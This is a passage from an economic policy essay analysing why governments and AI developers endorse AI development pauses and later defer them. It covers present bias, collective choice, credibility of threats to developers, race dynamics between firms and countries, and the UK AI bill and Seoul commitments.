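Spending on natural disasters offers some evidence about what voters reward. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared such spending with county-level results from five presidential elections. It estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Voters did not measurably reward the president's party for preparedness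 spending, but relief spending won the party roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

Despite the title of their paper, Healy and Malhotra doubt that shortsightedness is the main reason. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over the previous three years. Voters also responded to payments made directly to individuals but not to relief with shared benefits, such as money for clearing debris.

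Politicians may also expect little credit for a pause, because its benefits are shared and nobody can see the disaster it prevents. But this is as true when they promise the pause as when it is due to start, so it better explains why a government would never promise a pause than why it would break such a promise.

Voters may also care more about prevention than their votes suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed Americans for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* and found that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief, and real ballot measures on prevention were as likely to pass as those on other subjects.

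Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may hear less about prevention. They cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who put off an AI pause to please voters could be making a similar mistake.

### Combining patient and impatient members

A group can reverse its plans even if every member is consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example of two people with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 who decide by adding their valuations. Offered a benefit of 10 today or 15 tomorrow, they choose the 10, by 20 to 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they choose the 15, by 13.35 to 13.

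The same can happen with the pause that costs 10 and avoids harm of 13 one threshold later. A cabinet might have two ministers, one with a δ of 1 and the other with a δ of 0.5, neither of them present-biased.

| Minister | Value on the day | Value one threshold ahead | Value two thresholds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (δ = 1) | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Impatient (δ = 0.5) | −3.5 | −1.75 | −0.88 |
| Combined | −0.5 | +1.25 | +2.13 |

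The impatient minister always opposes the pause, but less strongly when it is far away, while the patient minister supports it equally strongly however far away it is. The cabinet therefore endorses the pause in advance and rejects it when the date arrives, even though neither minister has switched between supporting and opposing it.

In a large population, averaging people's discount weights can produce the hyperbola that beta-delta weights approximate. If people's discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on an event t periods away is 1/(1 + t), which gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

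Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group discount at different rates, any collective valuation that respects their unanimous preferences must either follow a single member or be inconsistent over time. A weighted average of their valuations always produces present bias. Majority voting can produce cycles, in which the group prefers one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

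However, the result of a yes-or-no majority vote on one fixed pause would not reverse unless the membership changed, because each consistent member would vote the same way at every date. Aggregation therefore explains deferral better in a cabinet that weighs how strongly its members feel than in a parliament that counts votes.

Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments, reported in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), in which participants made decisions for groups of people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of these "social planners" showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. About a third acted as if they wanted only to maximise the group's total benefit, and the rest also cared to varying degrees about how evenly it was shared.

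In a field experiment in Pakistan, reported in *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) asked 425 female community health workers to divide household visits between two working days, one week apart. The workers chose both individually and in randomly formed pairs, first a week before the earlier day and again on the day itself. When they chose on the day, individuals assigned about 9 per cent fewer visits to that day than they had in advance, and pairs about 13 per cent fewer.

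The more present-biased member of each pair had more influence on the pair's decisions. Differences between the members' discount rates also helped explain the pair's bias, as Jackson and Yariv's theory predicts. Pairs of health workers are very different from a cabinet, but the visits were part of their normal job, so the experiment was more realistic than many laboratory tests.

In an experiment by the economist Matthias Sutter and his co-authors, however, groups of three behaved more patiently than individuals, because at least one member had a lot to gain from waiting. A group could still be both more patient and more present-biased than its members, since patience is different from consistency. But the result suggests that a committee's behaviour depends on who belongs to it and what they stand to gain.

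### Caring less about every later generation

In Phelps and Pollak's original model, β is the extra discount that each generation applies equally to all its descendants. A generation may therefore refuse to make a sacrifice for its children, yet want those children to make the same sacrifice for its grandchildren.

This explanation fits slow problems, such as national saving, better than it fits AI. If capability thresholds come months apart, most of the people who bear the burden of a pause will also live to benefit from it. Differences between generations would matter mainly for harm to people not yet born.

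### Short horizons and the risk of extinction

An official who gives no weight to anything after the next election has a very low δ and, like the impatient planner in the earlier example, would not sincerely plan a later pause. People often blame political delay on such officials. Harstad and Kessler's governing party, by contrast, wants a later government to act because it cares about harm that occurs after it has left office.

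Fear of extinction can also make people impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models humanity as having a probability M of dying out in each period, so people multiply the value of an event t periods away by (1 − M)ᵗ. Parents discount the future less for their own mortality if they care about children who will outlive them, but extinction would leave no descendants. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it.

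A constant M lowers δ and leaves β unchanged, so it cannot cause a preference reversal. Its effect is also small unless the risk is high. A risk of 1 in 400 per threshold gives a δ of 0.9975, which reduces the value of the pause on the day from 3 to about 2.97. An otherwise patient planner would refuse the pause only if the risk exceeded 23 per cent per threshold.

Growiec and Prettner make an exception if people believe that a measure will reduce the risk, and they mention pausing the development of dangerous AI as a possible example. People who expect a pause to work can support it while becoming less pessimistic about the future. The paradox is therefore more likely to discourage people who doubt that a pause would make them safer.

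### Parties, civil servants and reputations

Political parties, civil services and reputations can all outlast individual officials, and a long-lived party has a reason to look beyond the next election. But even a party that expects to exist for a century can act as if it were present-biased, because it may prefer that its opponents bear the burden of a pause. Harstad and Kessler treat the party, not the official, as the planner, and its β is still below 1.

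Civil servants who stay on when the government changes have less reason to care which party controls the money, so Δ in the formula would be smaller for them. They can remind ministers of earlier plans and prepare a pause before it is due, but this does not raise the government's β much if ministers still make the final decision.

A government could keep a promise to protect its reputation if breaking it would make later governments less likely to keep theirs. Harstad and Kessler doubt that a country can enforce this on its own. After one government defers, the next would gain by forgiving it and trying again, so the first has little to fear. Voters or opposition parties could still punish a broken promise, but Harstad and Kessler's model leaves out elections, and p does not depend on what the government does.

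Estimates of β are much scarcer for governments than for individuals. Much public finance research assumes the bias. For example, in *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, Bergmann and Moretti model a present-biased government and look for the best rules to limit its deficits. Bisin and colleagues list several earlier papers that also assume governments have self-control problems, rather than deriving these from elections or voters. Such work can show what would follow from a low β, but not how low a real government's β is. The 0.7 in the pause example likewise depends on an assumed Δ/b of 0.6.

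Researchers could estimate Δ by comparing how the same party treats similar costs in government and in opposition. In the pause example, the party would value an immediate pause at 9.1 − 4 = +5.1 in opposition and at −0.9 in government. A party that demanded costly safety measures from its opponents and then resisted equally costly ones in office would fit this pattern, although it might also have learned something new or made its earlier demands just to embarrass the government.

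## How an unbiased government can still break its promise to pause

Turnover, biased voters and disagreements within a cabinet can all make a government behave as if its β were below 1. But a government with a β of 1 may also announce a pause and then refuse to carry it out. This can happen when it announces the pause to influence what developers do before the threshold. Once developers have made their choices, the pause can no longer influence those choices, and the government may find that pausing would do more harm than good.

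### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrated the problem with a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, but dams and levees are worth the expense once houses exist. The government announces that it will build no flood defences. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that the government will protect any houses they build, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

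The government in this story is neither impatient nor careless about the future, and Kydland and Prescott stress that the bad result is "not due to myopia". When the government plans in advance, it can see that refusing to build dams would leave any existing houses at risk and discourage people from building more. By the time it has to decide, people have already built, so it considers only the risk to their houses. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even if all households are identical, so it doesn't require a conflict between social groups.

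Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, and the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983. Unexpectedly high inflation can reduce unemployment for a while. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation brings a benefit of 4, while all inflation, expected or not, causes a loss equal to half the square of its rate. If people expect no inflation, the government does best to choose 4 per cent, for a benefit of 16 and a loss of 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent. The government still chooses 4 per cent, because anything lower would now raise unemployment. The country then loses 8 and gains nothing. Promising stable prices does not help, because the government would break the promise if people believed it.

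A carbon tax offers a closer parallel to AI safety. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) describes a government that announces a high tax so that firms will invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes. Firms that foresee the cut have less reason to invest. The paper suggests delegating the decision, an idea it takes from monetary policy.

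### A threat that developers can see through

A government could use the threat of a pause to make developers do more safety work. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from a published model.

The government has β = 1 and δ = 1. It announces that it will pause development at the next threshold unless developers have reduced the expected harm to 2. Without safety work, the expected harm is 14. Each unit of work costs developers 1 and reduces the harm by 3, and there is time for four units. A pause would prevent all the remaining harm at a cost of 10 to society, of which developers would bear 6.

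If developers believe the announcement, they do all four units of work, because losing 4 is better than losing 6. The harm falls to 2 and no pause is necessary. Society loses 6 in total, 4 from the work and 2 from the remaining harm.

But suppose developers do only two units of work, which leaves expected harm of 8. A pause would mean a loss of 10, so the government does not pause. Developers can predict this, and they know that the government would pause if expected harm were above 10, as it would be after one unit of work or none. They therefore do two units, the least that prevents a pause. Society loses 10 (2 for the work and 8 in expected harm), which is 4 more than if developers had believed the threat.

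The government's preferences have not reversed. With two units of work done, it would value the pause at 8 − 10 = −2 whether the threshold was near or far away. It wanted developers to expect a pause, but it never wanted to pause under those conditions.

Some research on AI regulation avoids this difficulty by assuming that the regulator always enforces its rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a regulator that can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to invest a minimum amount in safety. The paper assumes effective audits and sufficiently large fines, so the developer always complies. If a government might waive the fine when the time came, developers would have less reason to comply.

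Countries that want to deter each other can face the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an international pause in which the leading country threatens to restart development if a rival breaks the agreement. In one scenario, a race at the start of the pause would carry an 80 per cent risk of disaster, so the leader would rather keep waiting than retaliate. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

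Reducing the loss from carrying out a threat can also help in the example with developers. If society lost 7 instead of 10 from a pause, the government would pause whenever the expected harm was above 7. Developers would then do three units of work, as long as they would still lose more than 3 from a pause. Society's loss would fall from 10 to 8, even though no pause took place.

### How this differs from present bias

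A present-biased government that plans a pause wants the benefits of the pause itself, so it could make the same plan in secret. For the unbiased government in the game with developers, a secret plan would achieve nothing. An outsider who saw only the announcement and the broken promise could not tell the two governments apart.

The unbiased government can also predict its own behaviour perfectly. Unlike a naive planner, which expects to keep its promise, it may announce a pause that it knows it will not carry out, because the announcement is easy to make and some developers might believe it.

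Greater patience would not solve the problem, because a government with β = 1 and δ = 1 already gives later harm its full weight. Impatience would make it worse, since with δ at 0.9 the government would pause only to avoid harm above 11.1, and developers would do just one unit of work.

Patience can help if the same situation keeps recurring. Suppose developers test the threat by doing only two units, and if the government breaks its promise now, they will again do only two at the next threshold. Carrying out the pause would lose the government 2 today but save it 4 next time. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, derives a similar condition for countries that promise each other to contribute to a shared goal. In one version, countries with a discount factor of 0.9 keep their promises if others have at least an 11 per cent chance of detecting a breach and would then stop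 cooperating. Everyone would notice if a government failed to start a pause it had announced, but it is less clear that developers would keep disbelieving later governments, particularly after an election.

The government therefore needs to make its commitment credible to developers, not to improve its own self-control. Developers must see the commitment and believe it before they decide how much safety work to do. If the government bound itself after they had decided, it would only force itself into a pause it did not want.

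The EU's delay of its obligations on high-risk AI may partly fit this pattern. Companies that expected the delay had less reason to prepare, and the less they prepared, the more it would have cost them if the obligations had started on time. But individual companies could do little about the Commission's other reasons for the delay, such as the late technical standards.

### Rules and discretion

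Economists call a policy a rule if it limits in advance what the government may do, and discretion if the government makes the best choice it can at each date. According to Fischer (1988), discretion seemed better until 1977, because a government that was free to choose could always do whatever a good rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott showed that this argument missed a rule's ability to change what other people do beforehand, which a later decision cannot do.

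They also simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for business investment. After each change, firms altered their behaviour, and the government worked out a new policy from the latest data. In one simulation the economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated until it was worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, each change of policy caused a larger change in investment, and the process never settled down.

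Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everybody can see when a government breaks one. They suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by delaying any new rule for two years. If capability thresholds came every six months, a government that wanted to escape a pause would have to change the rule four thresholds ahead. However, the exception could be a weak point, because a government could declare an emergency when the pause was due.

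Clear rules can also stop firms from waiting to see what a government will do. *Providing Certainty* (2026) models a firm deciding when to make an irreversible investment. The firm would rather wait for more information, but the government can persuade it to invest now by committing to a policy for each possible situation. A developer might likewise put off safety work until it knows whether a pause is coming.

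The main argument for discretion is that a rule may require a pause when there is no need for one. Anthropic found that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the government has bound itself to its threat, but has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging the work inadequate and pausing even after developers have done all four units. Developers who do the work then expect to lose 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. This is less than the 6 they would lose by doing no work and being paused, so they do it, and society's expected loss is 7.6, compared with 10 under discretion. If the chance of a false alarm were above one in three, developers would do no safety work and accept the pause, and society would lose 10, the same as under discretion.

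The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as never giving flood relief, from rules that vary the response with the circumstances. The government's threat to developers is the second kind, because it depends on how much danger remains.

Another way to avoid broken promises is to choose a rule that the government will still want to follow later. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that does not know what an AI company has learned about the dangers of its technology. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as new information arrives. The cap always matches what the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, so the regulator never has a reason to abandon the cap. They prove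 that this is the only policy that requires no commitment among those that give the best guarantee in the worst case.

In their model, safety improves over time, more slowly when the technology is at a larger scale, but the company does not choose how much to invest in safety. In the example with developers, an adaptive limit would not achieve everything that a threat the developers believed could. To make developers do the last two units of work, the government would have to make a threat it would not want to carry out.

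### When present bias makes the threat weaker

A government can have both problems at once. With β = 0.7, it would pause only if the expected harm were above about 14.3, which is the pause's cost of 10 divided by β. If developers did no safety work, the expected harm would be 14, too low to trigger a pause, so they have no reason to do any.

| Government | Harm above which it would pause | Units of safety work | Remaining harm | Total loss |
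|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to its threat | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Unbiased and free to choose | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7) and free to choose | 14.3 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The bias raises the loss from 10 to 14 here by weakening the threat. It does not cause the government to put off a pause, since the unbiased government does not pause either.

Even a naive government would want to bind itself in this case. It expects to behave like an unbiased government, and if it assumes that developers expect this too, it thinks binding would reduce the loss from 10 to 6. Before developers choose, it values this reduction at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Binding would actually reduce the loss from 14 to 6, which a sophisticated government with the same β would value at 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The naive government sees only half the value of binding because it knows it has to convince developers but doesn't realize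 it also has to restrain itself.

If nobody would believe a promise, the government can still change what its successors will want to do. *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015) studies policymakers who cannot commit to future policy but can invest in technology today. Clean energy makes later cuts in pollution cheaper, so a present-biased government has an extra reason to subsidise it. The extra subsidy is proportional to 1/β − 1, which is 0 for an unbiased government and about 0.43 when β is 0.7. The government should also tax investments that make it harder to cut pollution later, such as drilling equipment. It should even tax measures that help people adapt to pollution, because they reduce its successors' incentive to cut it.

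Harstad's reasoning also applies to the earlier example of a pause that costs 10 and avoids harm of 13. A government with β = 0.7 values the avoided harm at only 9.1, so it would not pause. If an investment made beforehand reduced the cost to 9, it would. A sophisticated government with only one chance to pause would pay up to 0.7 × (13 − 9) = 2.8 for that investment. An unbiased government would pay only 1, because it would pause anyway. In Harstad's model, private investors do not try to influence the government. If developers chose their safety work with the government's decision in mind, as in the example above, even an unbiased government would have an extra reason to reduce the cost of pausing.

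Progress that a later government cannot undo is another substitute for a promise. In *Carbon prices for the next thousand years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2013) model successive generations with beta-delta preferences. No generation can dictate how much the next will save or pollute. But carbon emissions affect the climate for centuries, so today's cuts will benefit distant generations whatever the ones in between decide. This makes cuts more valuable to a generation that cannot bind its successors. With a constant discount rate of 2 per cent, the best carbon price in 2010 was €8.40 a tonne. With a rate of 2.6 per cent in the short term and 0.1 per cent in the long term, it was €116.40, although people saved the same share of their income. In *Consistent climate policies* (2018), they estimated that the value of this commitment makes the emissions tax 20 times as high.

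In an early version of their work, Gerlagh and Liski also found that enforcing the textbook carbon tax, which equals the damage that emissions cause to others, would leave society worse off than letting each generation choose its own tax. A rule that ignores the value of commitment can therefore do worse than discretion.

Completed safety research, like an avoided tonne of carbon, is hard for a later government to undo. It can lift a pause but cannot easily make people forget what they have learned. In the example with developers, an unbiased government could pay for the last two units of safety work itself and reduce the total loss to 6 without making any threat. A government with β = 0.7 would also find this worthwhile, because each unit costs 1 now and prevents later harm that it values at 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

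The government would have to pay before the threshold, because developers might not believe a promise to pay later. *Second-Best Renewable Subsidies* finds a similar problem in climate policy, where subsidies for clean energy are much less effective if governments cannot commit to their future plans. Subsidies also use public money, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* notes. If developers expected the government to pay for any safety work they left undone, they might do none and leave taxpayers to pay for all four units.

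## Telling a preference reversal from new information, race pressure and insincerity

A planner that endorses a pause and then puts it off may be present-biased. Or it may have learned that the danger is smaller, or the downsides of pausing larger, than it thought. It may fear that a competitor would gain, or it may never have meant to pause. All these planners put off the pause when it is due, but they differ in what they would honestly have predicted they would do, whether they wanted to bind themselves in advance, and what they would do if their competitors also had to pause.

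| Explanation | Honest forecast of pausing | Wants to bind itself beforehand | Would pause if competitors had to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive present bias | Too high | No | No |
| Sophisticated present bias | Accurate | Yes, if binding is cheap | No |
| New information about danger or cost | Right on average | Only if it can still respond to news | No |
| Fear of competitors | Accurate if it predicts them correctly | Only together with them | Yes |
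| Insincerity | Low, whatever it says in public | No, unless it needs others to believe it | No |

### Reversals without present bias

Suppose a pause costs 10 and the government expects it to avoid harm of 13, but will learn more about the danger before the threshold arrives. The harm has an 80 per cent chance of turning out to be 9 and a 20 per cent chance of turning out to be 29, which averages 13. An unbiased government values this pause at +3 in advance, but when the threshold arrives it refuses four times out of five, because avoiding harm of 9 is not worth a cost of 10. If it faced the same odds at each of four thresholds, it would have a 41 per cent chance of refusing every time.

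A government with β = 0.7 would make exactly the same decisions, so nobody could discover its bias by watching what it did. It values the pause at +2.1 in advance. On the day, it counts a harm of 9 as 6.3 and a harm of 29 as 20.3, so it refuses in the first case and pauses in the second.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove a general version of this result. When someone chooses between two options, an observer can rule out consistent preferences only if that person's later choice always contradicts the earlier one. Strack and Taubinsky apply this to an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about 50 per cent of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only 20 per cent did so on the day. People with consistent preferences could have produced these figures. Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling overfull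 on the day. Those who feel overfull strongly prefer the healthy snack, and everyone else slightly prefers the unhealthy one. People who don't know in advance how they will feel order the healthy snack to be safe. If 38 per cent of people don't know and the rest do, about half order the healthy snack in advance and a fifth want it on the day.

In another of their examples, people plan to do half of a job in the first of two periods, but on average do only 45 per cent of it when the time comes. These figures could imply a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what people learn between planning and working and how steeply the burden of work rises.

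The timing of a decision is no better as evidence of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person who has to finish a task before a deadline, when the burden of doing it varies at random from day to day. That person may wait because of present bias, or because tomorrow might be easier. In one example, two people each have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is unbiased, the other is sophisticated with a β of 0.8, and the burden of paying varies in a slightly different way for each. On any day when neither has yet paid, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point.

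Heidhues and Strack prove that the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β. They also prove the converse, that any such pattern fits any β, for both sophisticated and fully naive people, if the costs vary in the right way. A researcher who guesses how the costs vary can therefore get a precise but wrong estimate of β. When Heidhues and Strack simulated an unbiased person, whose β is 1, standard assumptions about the costs gave estimates between 0.56 and 0.82.

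Their theorem doesn't apply directly to an AI pause, which has no deadline and does more good the earlier it starts. But the burden of a pause also varies, and outsiders rarely know by how much. Heidhues and Strack found that knowing how much a person would pay to keep the option of waiting helps to estimate β. Even with that information, and with δ known to be 1, five periods of data on their unbiased person fitted any β from 0.82 to 1.28. Twenty periods narrowed the range considerably, but no government has yet faced that many thresholds.

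### Changes in what the planner wants

A planner can also change its mind for reasons unrelated to how close the decision is. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of preferences:

- *Stationarity*: the choice between two dated options depends on the gap between them, not on how far away they both are.
- *Time invariance*: the planner's preferences, counted from whatever day it is, stay the same as the calendar advances.
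- *Time consistency*: the planner ranks two dated options in the same way before and after the earlier date arrives.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A beta-delta planner is time-invariant but not stationary, so it must be time-inconsistent. A change of government can break time invariance instead, because the new government may have different preferences even if neither party is present-biased.

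Halevy asked students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. They chose once with the $100 available immediately and once with it four weeks away. Four weeks later they chose again, with the $100 now immediate. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were consistent over time. Of the other 61, 25 had treated near and distant payments alike at the start but chose differently four weeks later. Only 12 students showed both the time invariance and the non-stationarity that the beta-delta model requires, and only 3 of those 12 were biased towards the present. Shortage of cash may explain some of the other changes, since about half of the students who became more impatient as the date approached had chosen the immediate $100 in every question on at least one list.

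Halevy's distinction suggests asking a government that has just refused to pause whether it would endorse the same pause at the next threshold. The planner with β = 0.7 would say yes. An insincere government might too, so a renewed promise does not prove present bias. A government that has changed its mind about pausing would say no, so withdrawing the promise for all future dates is evidence against present bias.

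The distinction also qualifies the earlier result that a cabinet of patient and impatient ministers must be inconsistent. Millner and Heal argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group can be consistent over time if it gives up time invariance. The cabinet in the earlier example could do this by continuing to value the pause at +1.25, as it did one threshold ahead, instead of discounting afresh on the day.

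### Measured values of β

*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, found that people are only slightly present-biased about money and more so about other things. It combined 86 studies and corrected for the tendency to publish striking results.

| Type of reward | Average β (95 per cent confidence interval) | Harm per threshold below which a naive planner defers a pause costing 10 |
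|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.938 (0.905 to 0.972) | 0.66 |
| Other rewards, including avoiding work | 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) | 3.33 |

In the earlier example, where each threshold of delay causes harm of 3, a planner with the average β for money would not defer, while one with the average for other rewards would, but only just. Cheung and colleagues also found less present bias about work than about consumption. The revenue and growth lost to a pause are monetary, while the arguments and extra work it would bring ministers are closer to effort. If the money figure applies to governments, present bias can explain why they defer only those pauses that hardly seem worth starting.

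Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found the same contrast within one study, *Working over Time* (2015). Participants' choices about money were nearly consistent, but they showed considerably more present bias about work. Those who were more biased about work were also more likely to want a binding commitment. However, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that if people's circumstances could have changed between the two decisions, the data on work fit any average β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the estimates.

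Another meta-analysis, by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the convex time budget method (*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, 2021). It also found present bias on average, with large differences between studies and a modest tendency to over-report the bias. In the experiment on effort and money by Cerrone and colleagues, people chose 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate. They had predicted a 10 per cent reduction, so they foresaw most of their bias.

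These averages come from individuals, and turnover in office could make a government's β much lower.

### Patient players who refuse to stop

Competition can make even an unbiased planner refuse to pause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that could each deploy AGI first. The leader takes most or all of a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both countries lose D. Deploying costs the leader I, and the follower gets a share S of any prize. The payoffs are

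Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Each country prefers to lead whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 50 per cent, a disaster would lose each country 200, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets nothing. The leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100, so each wants to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did. Doubling D to 400 raises both expected losses by 100 and leaves the incentive to lead unchanged.

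Tan points out that this result holds whatever the countries' discount rates, because they compare the two roles at the same moment. It also holds without β. If each country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, fear of disaster gives it another reason to hurry. If a country in the example thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 40 per cent, it would gain an extra 0.1 × 200 = 20 by going first, so it would want to deploy first even if there were no prize.

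The weak point of Tan's comparison is its assumption that somebody is about to deploy. If one country holds back, its rival deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster, so holding back prevents nothing. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins, in which both countries can agree to hold back if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of going first.

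In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from a full pause to the maximum. Safety advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 6 per cent a year. Safety advances half as fast, so keeping pace with it would raise profits by 3 per cent a year without risk. If racing carries a constant risk, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety when that risk is above 3 per cent a year, and by racing when it is lower. This holds at any discount rate for which total discounted profits are finite. However, one firm might still gain by racing ahead while the other slows down, so the firms may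 race even when both would do better by keeping pace with safety.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a lasting joint slowdown. In a middle range, they may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. Patience, faster progress in safety and greater danger all favour pacing. Hiding new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

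The two models give different results on whether greater danger deters a race because slowing down achieves different things in each. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops gives safety time to catch up, and it can start again if its rival overtakes it. Under their pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader stops once it is far enough ahead of safety. A company that intends to pause only when it is in the lead may therefore be following a consistent strategy.

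### Tests that can separate the explanations

Forecasts are the most useful evidence, because a planner's predictions should come true about as often as it says they will. Suppose an official body forecasts an 80 per cent chance of a pause at each of four thresholds, and no pause ever happens. If the outcomes are independent, the probability is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. The same figure applies without independence if the body makes each forecast after seeing the earlier failures, because an honest forecast would already account for them. If it made all four forecasts at the start, one common cause could have prevented every pause, and the probability could be as high as 20 per cent.

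A record like this would be strong evidence that the body was badly calibrated, but it would not show why. The body might have been naive about its own bias, underestimated competitors, exaggerated in public or been too optimistic about plans in general. Honest uncertainty about the danger would be hard to blame, because the unbiased government that expected harm of either 9 or 29 would have put the odds of pausing at 20 per cent and would not have been surprised by four refusals.

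Revisions to estimates of the danger can also be informative if observers look at their size as well as their direction. In that example, the estimate falls from 13 to 9 four times out of five and rises to 29 once, so most revisions are downward but the average revision is zero. If, over a long series, estimates fell by about the same amount before every threshold, that would suggest the planner was finding reasons not to pause.

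Demand for commitment is weaker evidence. The same government would refuse to bind itself to the pause, because it values keeping the choice open at 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 and a guaranteed pause at 3. A fully naive planner would also refuse, for a different reason. An unbiased government might want to bind itself so that developers believe its threat. Strack and Taubinsky show that data on changed plans and commitments together still do not determine β.

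To test whether a planner is putting off a pause out of fear of competitors, an observer would have to see whether it still refuses to pause when competitors face the same limits. If it does, it must have another reason. But the limits have to be credible, because a planner that expects its competitors to cheat has as much reason to race as before.

A company can defer a pause only if the conditions for it have been met. If it promised to pause when its safeguards fell behind, and they haven't, it has nothing to defer. Someone other than the company should judge whether they have, because a company that wants to avoid a pause could redefine the safeguards it needs.

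Under present bias, the date of the cost matters even if its size stays the same. Suppose the government could borrow to defer the whole cost of 10 by one threshold. With β = 0.7, it would then value a pause now at 0.7 × (13 − 10) = +2.1 and would pause. A government that had learned the harm was only 9 would still refuse to pause, and so would one that feared a competitor. However, a governing party that expected to lose office might respond like a biased planner, since its opponents might have to repay the loan. Certainty may also matter. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain.

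Officials could test for a preference reversal by asking themselves, before a threshold and again when it arrived, how much later harm a pause would have to prevent to justify it. In the example, a government with β = 0.7 would answer 10 in advance and 14.3 on the day. Strack and Taubinsky show that such amounts can reveal β if they are stated in a unit whose value to the planner stays the same between the two dates.

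### The British AI bill

Present bias is not the best explanation for Britain's missing AI bill. Labour's promise named no threshold or date, so nobody can say that a trigger was met. Labour could also have proposed a law whose duties began years later. Drafting it would have taken ministers' time, but most of the burden would have come after it passed. A present-biased government should find such a law easy to pass and hard to implement, yet Labour never introduced one.

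Ministers' reasons have also changed in a way the beta-delta model does not predict. Waiting for a wider bill could have been procrastination, but Jonathan Reynolds's later objection applies to a national law whenever it is passed. The prime minister and the responsible ministers had changed by then, so the government may simply have wanted something different.

Reynolds's worry about access is reasonable, because Britain relies heavily on models developed abroad and losing the best of them would do real harm. But Britain already relied on foreign developers in 2024, so the worry reflects new information only if the models have since become more valuable or the developers more willing to withhold them. Both are plausible. The government's efforts to reach an international agreement fit its claim that no country can regulate alone, and the proposed inspection powers in the cyber bill make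 pure insincerity less likely.

The advice ministers received in 2024 and 2025 would help to distinguish between these explanations, especially any estimate of when a bill would be ready and any warning about access. The G20 could provide a later test. If other countries adopted similar binding rules and Britain still refused to legislate, fear of acting alone would no longer explain the refusal.

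### The thresholds promised at Seoul

There is even less evidence of present bias in the failure to agree on shared risk thresholds. The governments at Seoul did not say how likely they were to succeed. Writing down a threshold takes little effort at the time, although governments might resist it because they expect it to lead to burdensome duties.

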